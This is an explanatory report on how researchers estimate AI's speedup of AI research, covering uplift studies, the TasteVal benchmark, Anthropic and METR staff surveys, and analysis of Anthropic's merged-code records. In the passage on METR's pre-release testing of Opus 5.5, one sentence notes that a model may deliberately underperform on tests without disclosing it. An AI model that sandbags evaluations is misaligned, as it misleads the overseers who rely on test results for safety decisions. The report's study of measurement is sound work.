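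Once enough people have done a task without AI, researchers can reuse those results as a comparison for each new model and don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI again.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, and then time people doing it with the latest tools. Testing 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000 per new model, by the proposal's estimate, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. Nobody would have to work without AI, so refusals would not be a problem. But the time without AI would be a guess, and any error in it would affect the result for every model.

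METR has used a reconstructed baseline of this kind for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% increase in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and a baseline built from successful improvements could easily miss that time.

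METR then gave six AI models the same problem, with up to $10,000 each to spend. They started from a record set in March 2026, when training was already about 33 times as fast and the easy improvements were gone. If the average human cost includes earlier, easier steps, it will understate what the next 1% would cost humans, and the comparison will be too harsh on the AI.

A pilot that METR published in November 2026 compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and did not require anyone to work without AI. METR counted only active human time, which avoids the question of how to treat hours when an agent runs unattended.

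In principle, METR could link such comparisons, each between one model and the next, until it reached a group with no AI. The last comparison would still need people willing to work without AI, though only once. Errors would also compound. If three successive comparisons were each 20% too high, their product would be 73% too high.

### AI against human experts

Researchers can also have the AI do a fixed task alone and compare its result with a human expert's. An early example is RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024), which tests AI agents against experts on AI research tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) points out that a good score on such a test can come from good ideas or from good coding. To measure the ideas separately, it tests how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, which it calls experimental research taste.

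TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that models can't learn the answers. They published one unused task as an example. It comes with about five billion tokens (fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, including well over a billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. The goal is to select 500 million tokens that will train the best small language model, with every language counting equally. A contestant has to decide, for example, how to filter out spam and how often to repeat the scarce Zulu text.

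The contestant, human or AI, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Jaffe and Sherburn do not tell this agent whether it is working for a person or a model. The contestant uses the results to plan the next experiment and continues until they have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

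For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but Opus 4.8 wrote their code. The baseline therefore measures what human judgment can do with AI coding, rather than research without AI.

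The main measure is a ratio of chip time:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2x. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 0.25x. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn first calculate the ratio to an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then convert it into expert units. Otherwise, a model would get no credit for anything it achieved beyond the expert's final score.

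Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3x. On average, it needed less than half the chip time of the best expert. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15x to 4.37x, mostly because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of them, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its result. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68x, with an interval that includes 1x.

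The comparison disadvantages the AI in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn average each model over six attempts per task but count only the best human attempt, so the multiplier against a typical expert would presumably be higher. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. A lab could run the model about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result, though it would need far more chips.

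The size of the advantage depends heavily on how we measure it. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Final scores, not adjusted for chip time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. These results are compatible because progress on a fixed task usually slows as the easy gains run out. Suppose an expert reaches 98% of their final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that matches the final score in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2x, but its score is only about 2% higher than the expert's was at 20 hours.

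### From a test to a laboratory

TasteVal compares a model's judgment with a person's, but a lab's speedup depends on what its people and models achieve together. A lab that adopted Opus 5.5 would therefore not expect to do research 2.3 times as fast. If its researchers already follow a model's advice, their current pace includes part of the gain. Even a model that scores below the best experts could speed the lab up by running experiments that no expert has time to supervise.

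The speedup for a whole project is also likely to be smaller than the speedup measured on one part of it. As an invented example, suppose a project takes ten weeks, with two for choosing a problem, four for small experiments like those in TasteVal, and four for a large training run and its analysis. If AI makes the small experiments 2.3 times as efficient and nothing else changes, they take 1.7 weeks and the project takes 7.7, a speedup of 1.3x.

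Progress on TasteVal's tasks is also unusually easy to measure, because each task has a clear target and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Labs often have to work out for themselves whether they are making progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring information from four tasks, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. The drop suggests that some of the models' success depends on having a score to improve, though with so few tasks it could be due to chance. The experts had also kept their scoring information, so 0.54x probably understates how the model would do against people without it.

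TasteVal also doesn't measure how well models choose which problem to work on. The closest evidence is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often they preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among humans. This suggests models are well behind people at judging proposals. However, the test rewards agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

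Whether models lack originality is less clear. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions by how far they departed from published methods. None contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most people and most of the stronger models combined known methods, which may be the best way to spend 40 hours on one chip. People and models differed more clearly in how they handled noise. The strongest human contestants began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

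Tests that are closer to a whole job have given less favorable results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from Epoch, answers "No" based on early evidence. AI could still be speeding up research despite these results, because a model that can't do a job alone can save the person doing it a lot of time.

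METR treats test results as one piece of evidence among several. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) gave it five tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT contest, to help judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR did not convert the scores into a speedup multiplier. Test scores may also understate what a model can do, because the model may deliberately underperform without disclosing it.

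Human baselines are also becoming more expensive to collect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. By early 2026, METR had already found that models were close to exhausting its main set of tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks need longer human attempts, and at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allow for an expert's time, a single attempt at a month-long task would cost about $19,000 in salary. The expert would also have to work without AI for that month.

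## How far can staff surveys be trusted?

The easiest way to estimate a lab's speedup is to ask its staff. Nobody has to work without AI, the answers can cover meetings and the choice of experiments as well as coding, and a lab can ask about a model it hasn't released. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the average answer in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.5x to about 4x. But these answers are guesses about how people would have worked without AI, and the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

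### Anthropic's surveys

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they reported that Claude made them 50% more productive, and they estimated the gain a year earlier at 20%. Anthropic described this as a two- to threefold increase, which is true of the gain. But their reported productivity multiplier went from 1.2x to 1.5x, so by their own account the newer AI made them 25% more productive than the previous year's AI did.

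Responses varied widely around the average. About 14% of respondents said Claude had more than doubled their productivity, while some said they spent considerably more time on certain kinds of work when they used it, often because they had to debug its code.

About half of the respondents answered a post in one of Anthropic's chat channels. The company found the rest by writing directly to 207 people on 20 teams, and 31% replied. It warned that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part, and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because the survey was not anonymous.

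Anthropic's next two figures come from system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff. Their estimates of their productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% (2.52x) and a median of 100% (2x). With so few people, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one person answered 700%, the mean gain among the other 15 was about 115%.

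The choice of respondents also mattered. Anthropic's previous surveys had focused on the staff who used Claude most, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Respondents gave lower estimates than in the earlier surveys, even though the model was newer. A lab that shifted its sample toward heavy users could report a rising speedup even if its models hadn't improved.

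The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked technical staff about their productivity compared with having no AI help, and reported a wide spread of answers with a geometric mean of about 4x. The card doesn't give the number of respondents, but METR describes the survey as a 130-person poll on Slack, a workplace chat service.

The geometric mean of n answers is the nth root of their product. If three people answer 1.5x, 2x and 12x, the geometric mean is the cube root of 36, or about 3.3x, while the ordinary mean is 5.2x and the median is 2x. The geometric mean makes sense if errors are multiplicative, meaning that someone is as likely to answer double the true figure as half of it. It also gives less weight to very high answers than the ordinary mean does, so a few enthusiasts are less likely to account for the 4x.

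| Survey | People | Kind of average | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, recalling a year earlier | 132 | Not specified | 1.2x |
| August 2025 | 132 | Not specified | 1.5x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Mean | 2.52x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Median | 2x |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 | Geometric mean | About 4x |

The table doesn't show a reliable trend, because the surveys differ in who answered and in which average Anthropic reported. The models improved a great deal, so some of the rise is probably real, but we can't tell how much.

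Averaging individual answers doesn't give the speedup of the whole lab. Suppose every project passes through two teams, each of which used to take half the time. AI makes one team nine times as fast and doesn't help the other. The geometric mean of their speedups is 3x, but a project now takes 0.5/9 + 0.5 = 0.56 of the time it used to, a speedup of 1.8x. The lab could increase this speedup by moving people to the slower team, if they have the right skills.

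Anthropic has since surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, most of them not its staff. The breakdown in The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* supports a weaker claim than the title. About 33% of users thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60% to 90%, and 4% thought all of them, so the "half" of users in the title includes people whose answer may have been as low as 30%. The survey also measures what AI could do, not how much faster it makes people.

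### The dispute over the 4x figure

In a piece published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the Mythos Preview figure meant. The card did not define productivity or give the wording of the question. It was also unclear whether Anthropic believed the figure. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model.

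One natural reading is a labor uplift of 4x, which Greenblatt considered very unlikely. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55x, and he put research engineering alone at 1.75x. He drew partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, and thought that well-informed employees who had considered the question in some detail would answer closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

The difference matters for forecasting. If Greenblatt came to believe that the labor uplift was 4x, his median forecast for the automation of coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years, mostly because he would conclude that AI was already further along than he had thought.

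Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a lower estimate. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. In the Opus 4.6 survey that same month, staff reported a mean gain of 152%. Both could be right, because Amodei was probably talking about the company's overall output, while the staff were estimating their own productivity.

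Anthropic argued that the 4x productivity gain reported in its survey implied overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. This argument still holds if the survey result is inflated, since a smaller gain would make a doubling even less likely. Greenblatt disputes how Anthropic converted the productivity gain into overall progress, which is a separate question from whether the 4x is accurate.

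Anthropic gave more information about the poll when it released its next model, Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed this. His broader criticism was that the poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much an unreleased model was speeding up a leading lab. Outsiders could not try the model themselves, so understanding the poll's question mattered more than usual.

### METR's survey of technical workers

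METR tried to ask better-defined questions in its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked respondents how long last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves could replace them, and what fraction of the work's value they would have produced without AI. The medians of these three value measures ranged from 1.4x to 2x, compared with 3x for speed.

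METR asked about AI speedup with two questions designed to give equivalent answers, but people's answers differed noticeably. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half as much value in one month without it. Respondents also differed in which version they found most intuitive. A company that asks only one version could get a median of 1.4x or 2x from the same people, depending on which it chose.

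METR also asked one of its value questions about the past and the future. The median respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The recalled figure is close to what developers in METR's early-2025 trial estimated for themselves, which METR takes as a sign that the answers are consistent with earlier self-reports. But those developers were wrong, so both groups may have made the same mistake.

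The respondents were not a representative sample. METR found them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among METR staff and their networks. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. People who respond to such an email may have unusual views on AI or have thought about it more than most. More than a third of the sample were academics and PhD students, whose work may have little in common with that of a lab's engineers.

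METR gave respondents penalty points for contradictory answers, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind, or reporting that AI raised their speed but lowered their value. It removed the 10 of 359 respondents who had more than five points. About a third of respondents had none. The most common problem was dividing working time into shares that added up to far more than 100%, which is a reason to doubt the same people's estimates of hypothetical months without AI.

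Still, the three value measures were moderately correlated, and most of the main results didn't depend on how strictly METR filtered the answers. These checks can detect careless answers, but they can't detect when someone is firmly mistaken about their own productivity and answers every question consistently with that belief.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain in value. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

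This check covered only seven cases and relied on METR staff's subjective judgments of other people's work. Still, METR found none that clearly supported a tenfold gain in value. It did not review more ordinary answers in the same way, so we don't know whether people who reported 2x were exaggerating too.

METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group it examined. METR tentatively favors the explanation that its staff know about the gap between participants' beliefs and the measured results in its early-2025 trial, and correct for it. They may also correct too much, or do work that suits AI less well. An easy way to learn more would be to tell a random half of respondents about the trial before they answer. If that half gave much lower answers, we would know that the usual answers are easily swayed, but not which half was closer to the truth.

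To check the survey answers, METR also asked participants how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29%. This seems consistent with large gains in value, but METR considers it weak evidence. It did not know people's salaries and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from employer and location. Some people offered more than their entire estimated wage. A deeper problem is that most of the benefit of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. An engineer on a fixed salary could double their output with AI and have no financial reason to pay for it.

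The 4x gain reported by Anthropic staff may reflect speed rather than value. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys consider how long their current tasks would take by hand, including tasks they do only because AI made them easy. In METR's own survey, the median speed answer was 1.5 to 2.1 times the median value answers. If the same were true at Anthropic, a 4x gain in speed would correspond to a 1.9x to 2.7x gain in value.

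The developers in METR's 2025 trial also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by that as well would leave a gain of roughly 1.3x to 1.8x, a range that includes Greenblatt's 1.55x. This calculation is too crude to be an estimate, because neither correction comes from Anthropic's staff and the second comes from 16 people using much older tools. But it shows that staff could sincerely report 4x while AI was less than doubling the value of their work.

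### Why people misjudge their own speedup

People learn to estimate things by finding out how wrong they were, but someone who overestimates how long a task would have taken without AI never finds out. They also have less and less recent work without AI to compare with. METR's respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, so many of them would have had to remember their work in 2024, before their projects and skills changed.

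Staff may also be estimating how much more they produce rather than how much more value they produce. Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This included useful tests and documentation as well as optional extras such as interactive charts. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so about 16% of all their work would not have been done without it. If that is a share of their output and the extra work was worthless, their 50% gain in output would be a 26% gain in value. The extra work was surely worth something, so the true gain in value would be higher, but an employee asked for a single number is unlikely to make this adjustment.

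Survey answers can also be wrong because people tend to think of the tasks that AI has sped up most. They readily notice when a new model takes over a job that used to fill an afternoon. They are less likely to notice the time they spend checking its output, which is spread over the day in small pieces, and it takes them a while to see that another task has become the bottleneck. Relief at avoiding tedious work could add to the error, since it's easy to overestimate how long a tedious job would have taken. Anthropic found that 44% of Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks people would not have enjoyed doing themselves.

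The timing of the Mythos Preview poll may have made this worse. Anthropic first made the model widely available to its staff on February 24, 2026, and published the system card on April 7, so respondents had used it for six weeks at most. In the first weeks, staff made several claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that each contribution was real, but smaller or different than people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up on only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that staff had underrated.

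We don't know the typical size of the error well enough to subtract it from survey results. Published surveys tend to show larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. METR knows of only one study, its own early-2025 trial, that compared people's beliefs with measured results for the same people and the same quantity. That trial found an error of 40 percentage points among 16 developers, so such errors can be large, but this figure isn't a reliable correction for a different group using agents in 2026.

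### A survey used to rule out a risk

Anthropic used its survey of 16 people to assess risk as well as to estimate productivity. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The company based this mainly on the survey, because the model had done so well on most of its automated tests that those tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic asked respondents whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the tools around it.

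Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, argued that the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance that the model could replace a researcher at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

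The framing might also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision on whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. The table containing the key question had a label about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and they might have felt some pressure to change their minds. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it would be fairer to also question some of the people who answered "unlikely".

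One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic explained that the person had clearly been answering a different question. METR expected the company to correct the point in a revised report, and published a second version of its review on that assumption.

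METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this mostly on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could replace researchers, so even a perfect survey about replacement would have missed part of the risk.

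When Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos Preview, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the numbers had fallen after Anthropic contacted people to clarify their answers. It did not do that this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would have fallen again if it had. Leaving the answers alone removes one possible bias, but Anthropic may be right that some people misunderstood the threshold.

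Staff who estimate their own productivity have several reasons to guess too high, but they may guess too low if they know that a high answer could trigger extra safety requirements for their employer. A company that uses the same survey to measure productivity and to decide whether those requirements apply can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

### Better surveys

Surveys remain useful because they are much cheaper and quicker than trials or tests against experts. A lab can survey its staff in a few days and repeat the survey with each model. It can also ask what people used the AI for and where it failed, which helps explain the numbers. METR therefore wants AI companies to run more surveys and to define carefully what they are measuring, asking about value instead of speed.

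It also recommends asking managers, or staff whose job is to study productivity, about the gains across the company. These people see the results of many employees' work and decide how much to spend on AI, so they would be less likely to mistake enjoyable work for productive work. But managers don't see how fast the work would have gone without AI either, and those at an AI company have their own reasons to be optimistic about its product.

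Greenblatt would most like to survey employees who understand the various definitions of uplift in detail and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, but people interested in AI forecasting may share a particular view of where AI is heading. He would also like companies to publish the views of named leaders, and an outside organization to run the same survey at several companies. With identical definitions and methods, a difference between two labs' results would at least be easier to interpret than a difference between the results in two of Anthropic's system cards.

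If METR ran its survey again, it would make it shorter, because many participants complained of fatigue. To make the question about money more realistic, it would ask participants to name their price for going without AI for a month and then actually take AI away from some of them, with a known probability. That would give participants a reason to answer carefully. METR would also ask how much employers would pay to keep the tools, and how much workers value other things, such as their calendar software. Someone's answer about AI would be less impressive if they would also give up 29% of their salary to keep their calendar.

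METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. This would avoid much of the trouble caused by changing samples, and it could give a fair estimate of growth even if every answer were too high. Suppose a group's true gain rises from 1.4x to 2.1x, and its members always overestimate it by 50%. They would report 2.1x and then 3.15x, which is the same 50% growth. This works only if people exaggerate by about the same proportion each time, which might change if they become more enthusiastic about AI or read more about past mistakes. In March 2027, METR could also compare what its respondents report with the 2.5x they forecast a year earlier.

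## What can records of output say about a speedup?

Records of what people produced don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, and some go back to a time when AI could do very little of the work. The most widely quoted are Anthropic's records of merged code, meaning code its staff have added to the company's shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

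### Eight times as much code

The figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Code per person stayed roughly constant for four years and then rose in every quarter:

| Quarter | Code merged per contributor per day, relative to 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.2x |
| Q2 2025 | 1.5x |
| Q3 2025 | 1.9x |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5x |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8x |
| Q2 2026 | 8x |

The four flat years make this a better baseline than most. Anthropic hired a lot of people in that time, and the amount of code each one merged didn't change much, so it's reasonable to think output per person would have stayed near 1x without AI agents. The baseline isn't entirely free of AI, because staff were already copying snippets from chatbots by 2023, but this didn't noticeably raise the amount of code they merged.

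Anthropic gives different reference periods in different places: 2021 to 2024, 2021 to 2025, and 2024 alone. Using 2024 alone makes little difference, since output was flat until then. Including 2025 and counting every quarter equally reduces the rise from eightfold to about 6.9-fold.

Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to the "typical engineer", but the figure is an average over everyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months. If nine people doubled their output and a tenth person produced 62 times as much as before, the average would also be 8x. The set of contributors may have changed too. If salespeople have started submitting a little code with AI's help, they pull the average down, and engineers' output has risen by more than 8x. If many occasional contributors had stopped coding, engineers' output would have risen by less than 8x, but Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

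Anthropic warns that the 8x figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. That removes the most obvious motive for padding, though people may still care somewhat about a number their employer publishes.

### From code to labor uplift

In July 2026, Kwa, who works at METR, tried to infer Anthropic's labor uplift from the eightfold rise. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this requires an assumption about how code and other work combine to produce useful research. Economists call such a rule a production function. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

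value = code^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that people spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI helps only with code. If people produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, the value of their research rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The function has diminishing returns, since people need four times as much code to double that value.

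The labor uplift is very sensitive to β. If researchers spent a third of their time coding before AI, the same eightfold rise gives an uplift of 2x, and two thirds gives 4x. Kwa's value of one half is roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and doesn't come from a record of how Anthropic's staff used their time. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this value but keeps it fixed for simplicity.

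The assumption that AI helps only with code makes the estimate too low. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22x.

### Complements and substitutes

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how readily people switch toward something when it becomes cheaper. Two things with a σ of zero are useless without each other, like left and right shoes, while two things with a high σ are nearly interchangeable, like butter and margarine. When σ is 1, people keep dividing their time in the same way however fast coding becomes.

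A more general function allows any σ, as long as it stays constant. It is called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

value = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × (other work)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

We might expect the choice of σ to matter a great deal. For the engineer with a 40-hour week whose coding became five times faster, the value gain could be anything from 1.67x to 5x, depending on how well code substituted for other work. But there we started from the speed of coding. Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which also depends on how much time they chose to spend on it. With this starting point, σ hardly matters:

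| σ | Coding speedup per hour needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding with AI | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

In the earlier example of a 40-hour week, people coded for 20 hours before AI, and they now produce eight times as much code. If σ is 0.5, extra code isn't much use without more of everything else, so people cut their coding to about 7 hours and spend the 13 hours they save on other work, which rises by two thirds. To produce that much code in 7 hours, they must code 23 times as fast. If σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work, so people code for 33 hours and do only about a third of the other work they used to do. They then need to code only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount of code. The total benefit is nearly the same in both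 cases, though it comes mostly from freed time when σ is 0.5 and mostly from the code itself when σ is 2.

This is partly luck. Kwa shows that, for values of σ near 1, the sensitivity of the answer to σ is proportional to

(ln M)²/2 − ln M

where M is the factor by which code output has risen. The expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. If code per person doubled again to 16x, the same model would give an uplift of 3.2x with σ at 0.5 and about 5x with σ at 2. By Kwa's extrapolation, output had probably already passed 10x by the end of June 2026, so anyone repeating the exercise with newer data will have to know more about σ.

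The eightfold rise also makes very low values of σ hard to believe. Suppose code were worthless without a matching amount of other work. Even if coding were instant, people could at most double their other work, by spending all their time on it, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa rules out values below 0.5, arguing that Anthropic's staff are probably less than 23 times as fast at coding and spend more than 17% of their time on it. That seems reasonable, but it's no longer clear what counts as coding time. One Anthropic employee reported writing no code personally for about five months.

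The calculation so far treats all code as equally easy to speed up. Kwa also considers a case in which AI helps much less with high-stakes code, so that its speedup is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If people used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total code means they now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The labor uplift is then 2.49x. It stays between 2.33x and 2.66x if low-stakes code took up anywhere from 90% to 30% of coding time. Kwa's overall central estimate is about 2.5x.

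### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

These estimates rely on two further assumptions: that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before 2025, and that people divide their time in the way that most benefits research. If either is wrong, the true uplift is probably lower.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's best evidence is from METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten developers completed some tasks with AI allowed and others without it. They added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83x that Kwa calls "sketchy". If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is about 4.4x (8/1.83) rather than 8x. In the version of the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

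Kwa doubts that wordy code explains much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when output stood at 2.5x, and newer models don't seem to be much wordier. Most of the later rise to 8x therefore has to come from something else. Even if wordiness explained all of the first 2.5x, the remaining factor of 3.2 would still give an uplift of about 1.8x under Cobb-Douglas. But Kwa acknowledges that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, and that unread code can become bloated even if the model hasn't changed.

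Anthropic could measure this fairly easily by taking samples of its human-written and AI-written code, having a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and comparing how much is left of each.

Deleting lines wouldn't remove code that works well but hardly matters. In October 2025, Redwood Research published a guess that engineers would gain less than 2x even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. One reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so the guess would imply a sharp fall in the quality of merged code. But well-written code can still have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

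Anthropic describes a more useful case from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API, the service through which outside programs use its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Like other work that people take on only because AI has made it easy, they were probably worth much less than four years of a person's time.

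The CES function already allows for some of this, since each extra line adds less value than the one before. Kwa also argues that even the least useful code must have some value, because the person producing it could have written important code by hand instead. If AI makes them 25 times as fast at the less useful code, an hour produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand, and this must be worth at least one hour of the important work. The less useful code is therefore worth at least 4% as much as important code that takes equally long to write by hand. This minimum is very low, and it holds only if people spend their time sensibly.

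Engineers may spend more time coding than is most useful, because writing code with an agent can be more fun than reading papers or planning experiments. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and an engineer enjoys it so much that they increase their coding from 20 hours of a 40-hour week to 32. They now produce 5 × 32/20 = 8 times as much code but only 40% as much of everything else. If the value of their work follows a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, it has risen by a factor of √(8 × 0.4), or about 1.8. With their old schedule, they would have produced only five times as much code, but their work would have been worth about 2.2 times as much. A record of code output would therefore show a larger gain under the new schedule, even though the engineer's work is worth less than it would have been under the old one.

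This would be hard to detect even with a record of the engineer's hours. Applying Kwa's formulas to eight times as much code and 80% of time spent coding would give an uplift of 2.9x and a σ of about 1.9, which would imply that code is a good substitute for other work. The model infers what is valuable from people's choices, so it can't be used to check whether those choices are good.

Anthropic's count also includes code from people who work on products such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and speeding up their work may do little for AI research. If product engineers have gained more than researchers, the eightfold figure overstates the gain in research. The count also leaves out many of the scripts that researchers write for a single experiment, because they are never merged, so it may not capture the research code that changes fastest.

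Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, a researcher on the early-2025 trial, finds a 2x uplift plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6x under Cobb-Douglas.

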